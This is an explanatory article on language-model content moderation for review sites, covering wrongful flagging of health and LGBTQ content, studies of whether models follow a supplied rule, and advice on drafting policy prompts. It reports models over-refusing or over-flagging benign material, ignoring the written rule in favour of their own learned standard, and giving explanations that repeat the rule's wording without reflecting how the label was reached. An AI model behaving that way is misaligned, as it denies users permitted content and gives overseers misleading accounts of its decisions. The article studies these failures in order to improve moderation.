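The nursing bra review is about undoing the bra with one hand while holding a baby in the other arm. The word "nursing" should make that clear, but a model that reacts to "bra" and "undo" could flag it.

Many organisations that post about sexual health complain of this kind of error. The Center for Intimacy Justice, a US advocacy group, surveyed 159 charities, businesses, educators and content creators. Thomas (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reports that Meta had removed content posted by 63% of them, and TikTok by 55%. Context's *Google, Meta, others accused of blocking health content* reports that platforms were more likely to remove content as sexually explicit if it contained words such as "breast" or "vagina". Amazon had suspended accounts belonging to more than a third of the respondents.

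Some of the complaints concern advertisements for ordinary products. heise's *Digital censorship of intimate health* mentions one for menstrual underwear among material that platforms deleted, restricted or showed to fewer people. 김 describes a company whose Instagram advertisement for a maternity pillow disappeared. The company's owner says Meta blamed the word "pregnancy" and that the restriction ended only after ten months of talks. Meta says it allows women's health content and is consulting health groups to improve its systems. But Pinsof and York (2026) write in *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information* that people can still trigger a removal just by discussing their own medical experiences.

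The surveys don't provide an error rate, because they don't count the posts that stayed up, and people with a grievance are probably more likely to respond. They also include decisions by staff and decisions about advertisements, which often have stricter rules. They are good evidence that wrongful removals happen, but weak evidence of how well a language model applies a written rule.

*RELIANCE* (2026) tested moderation models on questions about pregnancy and birth, and on other models' answers to those questions. The percentages below are the shares each model flagged.

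| Moderation model | Users' questions | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 3.57% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 4.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0.5% |

The dataset has 56 questions, so 3.57% is probably two of them. One was about how much kicking a pregnant woman should feel, and OpenAI's service flagged it as violence. Llama Guard mostly flagged answers as specialised advice. These rates are low, and none of the errors the paper describes involve sex. But the questions were about medical care, and a frank review of a lubricant would be a harder test.

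A model can also treat the same borderline material differently from one run to the next. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the same prompt about anti-abortion movements 100 times, and the model refused it 75 times, though it had not refused it in earlier monitoring. Refusing to write about a subject differs from labelling a review, but a site that tests a borderline health review only once could likewise mistake one result for the model's consistent behaviour.

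### Gay and trans people

The review about the two grooms has no sexual meaning. A model that flags it is treating the fact that both partners are men as sexual content. A phrase such as "taboo relationships", from the film-review rule, makes this more likely because the model has to decide which relationships are taboo.

Older filters often made this error. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined pages that a list of forbidden words had removed from C4, a large collection of web text for training language models. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% were in largely sexual groups, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. The list was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a small manual check of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were non-offensive or non-sexual,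 including some about marriage and dating. The rest were offensive or sexual, which suggests how a classifier trained on web pages could learn to associate these words with pornography.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) filtered adult pages by web address instead of content to try to avoid the problem. But lists of addresses can have the same bias. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) used such a list, and 1,063 of the 32,870 French documents the list marked as adult came from tetu.com, which publishes LGBTQI+ content.

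More recent audits mostly concern hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, which relied heavily on the names of groups. They flagged too much harmless text about LGBTQIA+ people and missed coded hate speech against them. *SLAyiNG* (2025) ran two toxicity classifiers on harmless examples of queer slang. One flagged 7.81% of them and the other 31.16%.

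General-purpose models seem able to define much of this vocabulary. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) found that their definitions of queer slang are often accurate, though less so than people's. A model can define a word correctly and still flag it wrongly, a problem that *Policy Over Purpose* examines for reclaimed slurs.

None of these studies measures how often a model with a written rule about sexual content flags a review for mentioning a gay couple. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. At a conference workshop for queer researchers, four participants spent half an hour discussing an imagined system that removes "sexually explicit" images. They thought the most important question was who defines that phrase and whose norms the definition reflects. They also worried that such systems would remove images of drag performers and trans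 creators regardless of context. A discussion of an imagined system can't provide an error rate, but it identifies a weakness in one-line rules. If a site asks only whether a review is "sexually explicit", nobody outside the site can check whose definition the model is using.

### What an exemption can repair

Some written policies state what is allowed as well as what isn't. The policy in *X-Guard* (2025) permits discussion of sexuality and sex education, general information about sexual activities, and guidance on sexual health. With a clause like this, the nursing bra review is no longer a borderline case, and a customer whose review is removed can cite the clause in an appeal.

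An exemption has to be in the text the model receives. Broadhurst and colleagues say their rule on inappropriate content exempts medical discussions and educational material, but the rule as printed contains neither exemption.

*BingoGuard* (2025) divides sexual content into four levels instead of using an exemption. The lowest level covers sexual-wellness education and mentions of reproductive body parts, so a site could start flagging at the second. But the second level includes a user who wants to create a blocklist for sexual content, so the scale, taken literally, rates that request as riskier than sexual-wellness education.

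An exemption can't help if the model fails to recognise that it applies. The parental controls blocked anatomy homework whose purpose was clear, so a sentence exempting education might not have changed much. An exemption also can't help if another filter removes the review before it reaches the model, or if the developer has trained the model to refuse the subject.

The exemption for health products can also let sexual remarks through. Suppose the nursing bra review continues, "My husband says he's had years of practice." The new sentence is an innuendo, but a model could pass the whole review because it is still about a health product. Back Row's scope statement avoids this because the strongest passage sets the level for the whole review. Another site could add "The exemption covers the product and its use, not sexual remarks elsewhere in the review."

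Exemptions that name a group of people are particularly hard to word. "Mentions of gay or trans people are not adult content" could lead a model to pass an explicit account of a sex scene between two men. Requiring the same standard whatever people's sex or gender avoids this, and the site can check whether the model follows it. If "My husband and I both cried when the bride and groom danced" passes, the same sentence about two grooms should pass too.

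## Whether the model follows the rule or its own idea of adult content

An exemption for health products, or a clause that counts remarks about an actor's looks, works only if the model applies it. Before a model receives any rule, it already has a standard for what is unsafe, learned partly from its training text and partly from later training in which developers teach it to refuse harmful requests. On a plainly explicit review, this learned standard and almost any written rule lead to the same flag, so the flag doesn't show which one the model used.

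A model that follows the rule and one that follows its own idea of adult content can give different answers when the rule departs from the usual standard. Suppose a site changes its instruction from flagging "explicit descriptions of sex" to flagging "any mention of sex, however neutral". A parent's warning that "It has one short sex scene" should now be flagged, but a model that has learned to treat neutral information as harmless may still answer no.

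### Recognising the content and applying the rule

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, split a model's decision into two steps:

f(x | s) = g(h(x), s)

Here x is the text and s is the rule. In the first step, h, the model estimates the text's category and severity. In the second, g, it applies the rule to that estimate and produces a label.

A rule that counts innuendo as adult content covers the review "The gardener can prune my hedge any time". If the model reads the review as a remark about gardening, the first step has failed because the model has missed the innuendo. The second step fails if the model recognises the joke but still treats it as harmless.

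A failure to recognise slang is fairly easy to repair. Alloula and colleagues tested models on 194 English requests containing terms or events from after July 2024, then added a short explanation of each to the prompt. In one request, "LeBron" was a euphemism for masturbation, and the explanation changed about 38% of the models' answers. Across all the requests, it raised average F1 by 0.06. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R):

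F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A filter with a precision of 80% and a recall of 50% has an F1 of about 62%, which is closer to the lower of the two. Explanations unrelated to the request made little difference, so a site could probably add a short glossary of current slang without much risk.

When the second step fails, a glossary won't help, because the model has already understood the text. Instead, a site can have ordinary software do part of that step. Back Row's scope statement has four levels, so the model could return only the level, and the site's own code could hide anything at level 2 or 3. The model's learned standard might still affect which level it chooses.

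### Measuring steerability

Steerability is the share of labels that change when only the rule changes.

In the invented example below, a site has 100 reviews, of which 4 are explicit and 16 are suggestive. Its old rule counts only explicit content as adult, and its new rule counts suggestive content too. All four models label every review correctly under the old rule.

| Model | Labels that change | Correct changes | Steerability | Accuracy under the new rule |
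|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% | 84% |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5% | 89% |
| C | 16 | 4 | 16% | 76% |
| D | 16 | 16 | 16% | 100% |

Model A does not follow the new rule at all, but it would look acceptable on accuracy alone. It is still right 84% of the time because most reviews get the same label under both rules. Model C changes exactly as many labels as it should, so it would look as good as Model D on steerability alone, but 12 of the labels it changes belong to clean reviews.

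### Thirteen models and two altered rules

Alloula and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models and three guard models: Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Their largest new dataset had 779 requests to chatbots in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Professional annotators had recorded each request's category, its severity and whether it was safe, so the researchers could work out the right answers under a new rule without relabelling the requests.

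The original rule covered five subjects, including self-harm and sexual content. It allowed neutral information about sex but treated content meant to arouse as unsafe. The first altered rule made any mention of sexual content unsafe and any mention of self-harm safe. The second made any mention of the five subjects unsafe, even in a neutral question. Neither altered rule made sexual content safe, a change the paper mentions only as a hypothetical.

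On average, the models changed about 5% of their labels when more than 15% should have changed. Removing the original rule from the prompt changed accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. An ordinary accuracy test with a conventional rule therefore can't show whether a model uses the rule at all.

The researchers then replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the labels 1 and 2 and removed the word "safety" from the task. Steerability more than doubled but still fell short of what the altered rules required. The table shows the average balanced accuracy on the multilingual requests. Balanced accuracy averages the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a model gets right, so guessing scores about 50%.

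| Rule | Labels "safe" and "unsafe" | Labels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Sexual content always counts, self-harm never does | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Any mention of the five subjects counts | 54.1% | 55.9% |

Neutral labels recovered all the accuracy lost under the first altered rule but little of what was lost under the second. When the models judged chatbots' replies as well as the requests, neutral labels lowered the score under the second rule from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the level of guessing. In that case the models probably behaved more like model C than model D.

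The two prompts also differ in layout. The original prompt defines low and high severity for each subject, and the model has to combine those definitions with a separate statement that only high severity is unsafe. The prompt with neutral labels states directly which content belongs in category 1 and which in category 2. Some of the improvement may come from this simpler layout, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the word "unsafe".

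Another test used a deliberately absurd rule, under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most models correctly labelled more than 95% of a set of texts about sports and other harmless subjects. The researchers then applied the same rule to the multilingual requests, none of which mentioned sport, so even the harmful ones counted as safe. Most models got these right too, but the Claude models, Tiny Aya (a small model from Cohere) and Nemotron mislabelled more than 15% of them.

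Most of the models could, however, set aside their learned standard and call a harmful request safe when the rule was about something unrelated, such as ball sports. This may be because such a rule makes it obvious that "unsafe" has an unusual meaning, whereas one altered clause in a familiar safety policy doesn't. If so, a site with an unusual definition of adult content should state prominently how it differs from the ordinary one.

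Models that adapted to one altered rule also tended to adapt to the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability had no significant correlation with accuracy, though with 13 models only a fairly strong correlation would be significant. A site can't assume that the most accurate model on a standard benchmark will be the best at following an unusual rule.

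Alloula and colleagues conclude that models are broadly not steerable on safety. Their evidence supports this for the models and rules they tested, but the newest model dates from March 2026, and later ones may do better. They also cite a 2026 study of four models, some of which did adapt when the definition changed from strict to lenient.

### When the explanation follows the rule and the label doesn't

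*Policy Over Purpose* gives moderators a reason to doubt that a model that explains its flag in the words of the rule actually applied the rule. The study covers 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. People can use these slurs to insult a group, but members of the group can also use them to express pride or friendship, which is called reclaimed use. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and for about 59% of the posts, the majority label was reclaimed.

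The study compared four general-purpose models with four moderation systems. One prompt asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, and another also defined both terms. The definitions improved the labels from GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation system, and worsened those from Llama 3 and WildChat. The study ran Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard only once and classes them as impossible to steer. That claim is too strong for Llama Guard, since Majumdar and colleagues got slightly better results by giving it Bluesky's policy.

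The models' explanations changed more uniformly. The explanations cited features of the post, such as emojis and hashtags, when the prompt had no definitions, but repeated the prompt's vocabulary when it did, often for both labels. The word "reclamatory", which only the longer prompt contained, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was *derogatory*.

The study concludes that definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than how they made them. That comparison is hard to quantify because vocabulary and labels have no common scale. The decisions also changed considerably, with F1 rising by 0.11 to 0.27 for the systems that improved. But the explanations clearly aren't good evidence that a model applied the rule. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard similarly warns that the model's written reasoning can include invented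 content that doesn't reflect the policy it received.

The eighth system, ShieldGemma, returns a score instead of an explanation, so its response to a new clause is easier to follow. The researchers added a sentence to its hate speech policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. With reclaimed posts as the positive cases, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

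F1 could rise because ShieldGemma had been flagging too many reclaimed posts, which were the majority. Any general reduction in scores would bring many of them below the threshold of 0.5, but would also let some real insults through. For one slur, the exception lowered the scores of derogatory posts by 0.05 and those of reclaimed posts by only 0.02, the opposite of its intended effect.

The larger overall fall for reclaimed posts could mean that ShieldGemma partly understood the exception, or that the new clause lowered the odds of a violation by the same factor for every post. Suppose the clause halves those odds. A score of 0.95 falls to about 0.90, while a score of 0.60 falls to about 0.43. If derogatory posts start near the top of the scale and reclaimed posts nearer the middle, the reclaimed posts fall further although the order of the posts hasn't changed. To tell the two explanations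 apart, one would have to check whether a higher threshold on the original scores gives the same flags.

### How far this applies to sexual content

The meaning of a slur depends heavily on who uses it, which is often unclear from the post. Most sexual content in reviews is easier, because "They have sex on the kitchen table" means the same thing whoever writes it. The poor results on slurs are therefore weak evidence of how models handle plain descriptions of sex. They are more relevant to innuendo, where a model may have to infer what the reviewer meant.

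ShieldGemma's response to the exception is more likely to carry over. Suppose a clothing shop adds "Mentions of underwear are not a violation" to its rule. The score for "Finally, a nursing bra I can undo with one hand" should fall, but the score for a lewd remark about a customer in a nursing bra might also fall. If the shop tested only harmless reviews, it would see the exception working but couldn't tell whether it also lowered the scores of lewd ones.

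The altered rules tested by Alloula and colleagues are more relevant here because one of them made all sexual content count. But that rule also changed the treatment of self-harm, and the published averages combine the two changes. The texts were also requests to chatbots, and developers train models to decide whether to answer such requests. The standard a model learned in training may therefore affect its judgments of these texts more than its judgments of film reviews.

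The result with neutral labels suggests that a review site should ask the model what a review contains instead of whether it is safe. "Does the reviewer make a sexual joke?" leaves the model less room to apply its own general idea of harm than "Is this review unsafe for children?" Numbered levels also avoid the word "unsafe", but they can introduce their own bias, as Hu found when swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag".

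### Training on rules that contradict each other

Developers have tried to make models follow the supplied rule by training them on examples where the learned standard gives the wrong answer. *CoPE* gives the most detailed account of this. It starts with a moderate rule for each of seven subjects, including sexual content, and adds four variants ranging from permissive to strict. For some subjects, it also makes small changes to each version, such as removing one type of content. It labels the same texts under the different versions and trains a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on the results.

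When the training data pairs the same review with different rules, "There's a bit of nudity in the sauna" might appear once with a permissive rule and the label 0, and again with a strict rule and the label 1. A model that ignores the rule must get one of them wrong. Training can reduce the error on both examples only by making the model's answer depend on the rule's text.

The test of CoPE used posts and versions of the rules that were not in its training data. On sexual content, CoPE had a precision of 96%, a recall of 83% and an F1 of 89%, compared with an F1 of 82% for GPT-4o, 85% for ShieldGemma and 60% for Llama Guard 3. The labels came largely from a tool built on GPT-4, with people correcting doubtful cases, so the scores partly measure agreement with another model.

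An F1 of 89% also doesn't measure steerability, because it combines results from different rules and doesn't show how many labels changed correctly between the permissive and strict versions. The CoPE paper notes that no accepted measure or benchmark of steerability existed. ShieldGemma came within 4 points of CoPE, even though the paper classes it as a model with fixed categories. The paper tested such models only on rules that fitted those categories, so the comparison is a weak test of whether CoPE's special training was necessary for sexual content.

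The training method needs rules clear enough for people to reach almost the same labels, with an F1 of at least 0.9 between them. The researchers also avoided rules that require guessing a writer's intentions. This matters for innuendo, because a rule that flags "Up in seconds, which is more than I can say for my husband" requires such a guess.

CoPE's makers have a commercial interest in the results. Their company, Zentropi, sells access to its models through a hosted service with a free tier. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the page for a successor released in 2026, includes a newer comparison on sexual content:

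| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-A (the 2025 model) | 98% | 93% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94% | 89% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 91% | 89% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 82% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 95% | 88% |
| ShieldGemma | 91% | 77% | 83% |
| CoPE-B (the successor) | 69% | 98% | 81% |

Zentropi describes CoPE-B as more steerable than CoPE-A, but on sexual content it is much less precise and scores slightly below ShieldGemma. Zentropi suggests writing a policy that better matches the customer's labelled examples. That may work, but it means a site can't expect its existing rule to produce the same flags on the newer model. Zentropi promises a separate benchmark of steerability, but the page gives no results from one.

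The figures for toxic speech are stronger evidence that special training can matter. Zentropi defines toxicity narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation. GPT-5.4 found every positive case under this rule, but its precision was only 41%, probably because it applied the ordinary, broader meaning of "toxic". CoPE-B had a precision of 76% and a recall of 85%. The general-purpose models did much better on sexual content, perhaps because Zentropi's rule for it was closer to the usual meaning.

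### gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model's label was right under every policy.

The table shows the share of correct answers before and after OpenAI trained the two gpt-oss models to label content under a policy.

| Model size | Original gpt-oss | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 120b | 32.5% | 46.3% |
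| 20b | 32.1% | 43.6% |

On the same test, the larger general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses internally, scored 52.2%.

These percentages look low because a model has to be right on every policy at once. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but a model that was independently right on each of five policies 86% of the time would be right on all five only 47% of the time. The most useful comparison is between each safeguard model and the gpt-oss model OpenAI made it from. Training on policy labelling raised the score by 12 to 14 points.

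Training on policies helped less on two public test sets, raising F1 by between 2.5 and about 4 points. OpenAI used its internal safety policies for one set and a short handwritten prompt for the other. In Zentropi's test on sexual content, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 2 points higher than gpt-oss-20b but lower than the larger gpt-oss-120b, which was not trained on policies in this way. A site with one fairly conventional rule about sex may gain little from choosing a model trained on policies.

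Shieldstral's developers also used contrasting examples in training, and they built a separate test of how well the model adapts to categories that differ from those in the training data. For this test, a language model rewrote a harmless text in two ways, for example as erotic content and as pornography. Shieldstral was then asked whether each version was erotic content, and the correct answer was yes only for the erotic version.

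Overall, Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3% and the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had 94.1%. On erotic content they scored 94.2% and 96.4%, while ShieldGemma scored 39.2% and Llama Guard 4 scored 19.6%. If half the texts fit the category, a filter that answers yes to everything has an F1 of 67%, so ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4 did very badly on erotic content.

The test in *Shieldstral* shows that a model can answer the question it is given instead of reacting to anything harmful. But the test's categories deliberately differ by type of harm, not severity, so it doesn't measure whether a model can flag strong sexual content while allowing a mild joke on the same subject, which is the distinction many review sites need.

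### Whether the results conflict

Most of these results are compatible because the tests put different demands on the models.

| Test | What changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Alloula and colleagues | The rule, with the same texts | About 5% of labels change when over 15% should |
| *Policy Over Purpose* | Definitions or an exception, with the same posts | Some systems improve, others get worse |
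| *CoPE* | The posts and the version of the rule | F1 of 89% on sexual content |
| OpenAI | Several policies for each text | 46.3% right under all of them |
| *Shieldstral* | The texts, with the same question | F1 of 91.3% across categories |

Alloula and colleagues mostly tested models that hadn't been specially trained to follow supplied policies, and they didn't test CoPE or Shieldstral. Their broad conclusion is therefore compatible with the claim that contradictory examples can make a model more steerable. The only direct overlap is gpt-oss-safeguard, which they don't single out as unusually good or bad on the altered rules.

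Shieldstral did well on machine-written texts that each fitted one category, but in the Bluesky test it flagged far more random posts than people judged unsafe. Ordinary posts and reviews contain many passing mentions and half-serious remarks that a generated test set may leave out. The favourable results for CoPE, gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral come from the organisations that made the models.

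A site that wants to flag only explicit descriptions of sex can start with a general-purpose model, because the site's rule is close to the usual standard. Special training is more promising for a site whose definition is stricter, looser or unusual, such as one with a clause that counts compliments on an actor's shoulders as adult content. None of these studies tested a clause like that, so the site would have to run the candidate models on its own reviews with and without the clause.

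## Writing and revising the instruction

When people did the labelling, their questions forced the writer of an instruction to be precise. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) gives the example of annotators looking for protests, who would ask whether labour strikes count or how many people have to be present. A language model given only the word "protest" just returns a label, so the writer may never notice those questions.

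### The drafting procedure

The writer can go through the missing questions in order.

1. Name the object the model should judge, for example "the title and text of the review, not the film". Otherwise the model may recognise an erotic thriller from its title and flag a review that only praises the score.
2. Define each term by something a reader can find in the text. If "sexual content" has no definition, the model falls back on the standard it learned in training. Back Row's scope statement counts "anything written to arouse", which calls for a guess about the writer's purpose. "Describes physical arousal" is narrower, but two readers can check it.
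3. List what counts and what doesn't. With only the first list, the model has to work out where the list stops. Google's *Sexual content*, a policy that restricts advertising next to sex tips and libido supplements, pairs images that count with educational images that don't.
4. Settle conflicts between clauses. Meta's *Helping Teens See Age-Appropriate Content* bans graphic descriptions of sexual encounters in Stories "unless it's humorous or satirical". The exception has priority there, so a review site that copied the clause would let its crudest jokes through. If a rule bans detail and allows jokes without ranking the two, the model may decide differently from one review to the next.
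5. Add examples near the line. A sex scene and a compliment about the songs are too far apart to show the model where the boundary is. "He's very handsome" next to "He can come home with me" shows where a remark about looks becomes a sexual wish.
6. Say what to do when the text leaves real doubt. A model that has to answer yes or no will guess, and the site can't tell the guesses from the clear cases. A third answer can send those reviews to an editor, but the rule has to limit it to a particular kind of doubt, or the editor may receive half the site.
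7. Fix the answer format. Software that looks for "1" could treat "Yes, although it's mild" as a no.

Careful definitions can prevent some conflicts. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) includes a policy with separate categories for hate speech and offensive speech. Vulgar language counts as offensive only if it doesn't attack a protected group, so a vulgar attack on such a group fits only the hate speech category.

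### The gpt-oss-safeguard guide

In October 2025, OpenAI and ROOST, a non-profit that publishes open-source safety tools, gave similar advice in their guide to gpt-oss-safeguard. They divide an instruction into four parts: what the model must do and how it must answer, definitions, criteria for violating and non-violating content, and examples. They recommend 4 to 6 short borderline examples, some violating and some not.

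They also advise against words such as "generally" and "usually". For example, "Remarks on looks are generally fine" implies that some aren't, without specifying which. The instruction should provide a way to send ambiguous cases to manual review and specify which clause has priority when two conflict. The answer format should appear near the top and again just before the examples.

The suggested best length is 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, though the model can still give reasonable answers with about 10,000 tokens. Several policies can share a prompt, but each added policy brings "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". Back Row, which has separate labels for sex, violence and swearing, might therefore get better labels from three prompts than from one, but the model would have to process every review three times.

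This advice comes from the model's own makers, who attribute the suggested length to "early testing", publish no figures for it, and tell users to experiment. Their sample spam policy also breaks some of their rules. In it, they first ask for VALID or INVALID and later for two coded labels per item. They also tell the model to lower the severity of unclear cases and to give suspected automation at least medium severity, but they don't say what to do with an unclear message that looks automated.

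Other evidence supports including all the parts, but not necessarily keeping to the suggested length. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) removed parts of a written coding guide one at a time, and the small model it tested did best with the complete guide. The researchers were cautious about generalising from one guide and one model. In the Bluesky study, models did well with a policy of about 3,000 words, far above the suggested range. But when Majumdar and colleagues asked two of the models to cite the rules behind their decisions on already moderated posts, each cited only about half of the 177 rules. A model's citations are weak evidence of what affected its answer, but rules it never cites are sensible candidates for cutting.

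### Published policies as a starting point

A site can adapt an existing instruction. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced six policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, one of them on graphic sexual content. Two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, advised on them. OpenAI says that even experienced teams struggle to turn a safety goal into a precise rule, which can lead to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering. It calls the policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them.

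Judging by its title, the sexual-content policy suits a site that wants to flag graphic material. A site that also wants to flag innuendo or compliments on an actor's shoulders would have to extend it. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, the collection of files behind the announcement, includes test examples for each policy and tells developers to run them before releasing an edited prompt. These tests work for edits that aren't meant to change what gets flagged, but a site that adds "Count innuendo" would need new test labels.

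Policies written for people usually need more work before a model can use them. Google's *Sexually explicit content* bans "graphic sexual text, image, audio, video, or games" and lists examples such as sex acts and graphic nudity. A moderator would probably understand that a film review can mention a sex act without being graphic. The policy doesn't make this explicit, so a model could reasonably treat the listed acts as forbidden subjects. To turn the policy into an instruction, a review site would have to define "graphic", list what is allowed and add sample sentences.

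### Finding ambiguous wording with a second version

An ambiguous sentence can seem clear to its writer. *CoPE* describes a method called Binocular Labeling, which finds such sentences by comparing the labels a model gives under two wordings of the same rule.

1. A person writes the main version.
2. A language model rewrites it, changing as much of the language as possible while keeping the meaning, format and length. The researchers used Claude 3 Opus and corrected odd word choices by hand.
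3. A labelling tool, in this case one built on GPT-4, labels a set of texts under the rewritten version and then labels the same texts under the main version.
4. People set aside the texts with matching labels and read the others. For each one, they keep the label that follows the main version more faithfully.
5. They revise the main version to remove the ambiguities they found, with help from the tool's explanations of its labels.
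6. They have the model rewrite the new version and repeat the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9.

Suppose Back Row's main version reads "Count remarks on how attractive an actor's body is", and the rewrite reads "Include praise for a performer's appearance". The review "She has the most beautiful eyes in Danish cinema" gets a no under the first and a yes under the second. The editors now see that they have to decide whether remarks about faces count, and they change "body" to "body or face".

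In a hypothetical test on 1,000 reviews, the main version of the instruction flags 60 reviews, the rewrite flags 70, and both flag the same 52. The F1 is 2 × 52 / (60 + 70), or 0.80, so the wording needs another revision. The editors have to read only the 26 reviews that the two versions label differently. After the revision, the versions flag 64 and 66 reviews, with 60 in common. The F1 rises to 0.92, and the editors can stop revising.

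A high F1 shows that the labels no longer depend much on the phrasing, but the labels can still be wrong. If the model misses the same innuendo under both versions of the instruction, the labels match and nobody reads the review. Reading a small sample of the reviews with matching labels would reveal some of these errors.

The rewriting step can also hide an ambiguity. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) found that when a language model paraphrased ambiguous questions, the paraphrase could keep only one meaning and so reduce the uncertainty the researchers were trying to detect. Rewriting a policy is a different task, but a rewriter could also turn "suggestive" into "sexually explicit" and lose the doubtful cases. A person should therefore compare the rewrite with the original policy before labelling starts.

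A second labelling model is another useful check. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a study in which different interpreters of the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time. A rule that one model applies consistently may still be unclear to another model or to the site's staff.

When a model disagrees with existing human labels, either the rule or the labels may be at fault. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) traced some errors in labelling political violence to defects in the coding guide. In other cases, near-identical reports of security forces destroying militants' houses had different reference labels, so no rewording of the guide could match both.

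After changing a definition, the writer has to check the examples. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out that a model can draw on the definition, on what it associates with the label's name, or on the examples. If Back Row starts to count remarks about faces but keeps an old example that marks such a remark 0, the example contradicts the new definition.

A revision can also widen the rule, even if its writer considers it a clarification. Roblox's *Clarifying Our Policy on Romantic and Sexual Content* (2025) added an explicit ban on content, settings or behaviour that *implies* sexual activity. A similar change at a review site would mean flagging some innuendos that the old rule allowed.

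### How much better wording helps

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) reports the clearest gain from revising an instruction. The three researchers labelled 100 political texts, then wrote a clearer coding guide with better definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and advice on mixed cases. Agreement among the three rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with most recent models also rose, reaching 0.54 to 0.64 for several of them.

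Part of the human labellers' gain may come from practice, because the same three people wrote the new guide and relabelled texts they had already seen. Practice can't explain the models' gains. Two small older models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer guide, so a site that chooses a cheap model should check that the model can use the extra detail.

*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* measures what a full policy adds to a one-sentence definition. Its program searches the web for material about a category, and a language model turns the results into short rules, merges duplicates and sorts the rules into sections. The researchers then gave the policy to two small models and compared their labels with those of a public test set. The table shows F1 for sexual content and the average over five categories.

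| Text in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, sexual | Qwen2.5 7B, average | Qwen2.5 7B, sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence definition | 0.752 | 0.916 | 0.810 | 0.939 |
| Six random examples | 0.707 | 0.923 | 0.741 | 0.927 |
| Policy from OpenAI's Deep Research | 0.776 | 0.828 | 0.800 | 0.919 |
| Policy from the new program | 0.792 | 0.910 | 0.831 | 0.949 |

The new program's policy raised both averages but changed the scores for sexual content by no more than 0.01. That fits the paper's claim that the category was already well specified, since its one-sentence definition came from OpenAI's moderation service and included exceptions. The scores were also above 0.9 to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

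The test may also have contained few borderline cases. It compared undesirable sexual texts with safe ones and left out texts that were undesirable for other reasons. If most of the sexual texts were obvious erotica, a model could find them with either policy, and better wording on innuendo would barely affect the score.

Wording still mattered for sexual content. The policy from Deep Research, OpenAI's general research tool, lowered Llama's score in this category from 0.916 to 0.828. The most likely explanation is that the short definition was clear enough for the texts in this test, but we can infer little from that about suggestive reviews.

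Some of the program's rules also fit the task badly. It turned a newspaper report on how sex offenders write into a rule that sexual messages often use "I" less and "you" more. Under that rule, a harmless phrase in a review, such as "You'll love it", would count as a weak sign of sexual content.

The same researchers tested advertisements against a company's own standards, and the experts' rules worked clearly better. Over four categories, F1 averaged 0.69 with one-sentence definitions, 0.75 with the program's policies and about 0.85 with the experts' policies. The largest gap was in financial claims, where the company's requirements were hard to find on the web. Similarly, only a review site's editors can say whether a compliment about an actor's shoulders should be flagged.

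### Deciding by precedent

A site can also skip the definitions and label new posts by comparing them with posts it has already labelled. *Case as Judge* describes CaseLaw, a system from Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote. One model extracts the main claim, the topic and the riskiest phrases from a post, and another turns them into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 labelled posts. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts only if the new post is close enough to it. The post gets the most common label among the cases that count, or goes to a person if none do.

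The main test used posts about antagonism between men and women, labeled by four risk levels. A policy change then added exemptions that altered the labels of 20% of the posts. The table shows precision and recall, averaged over the four levels.

| Method | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
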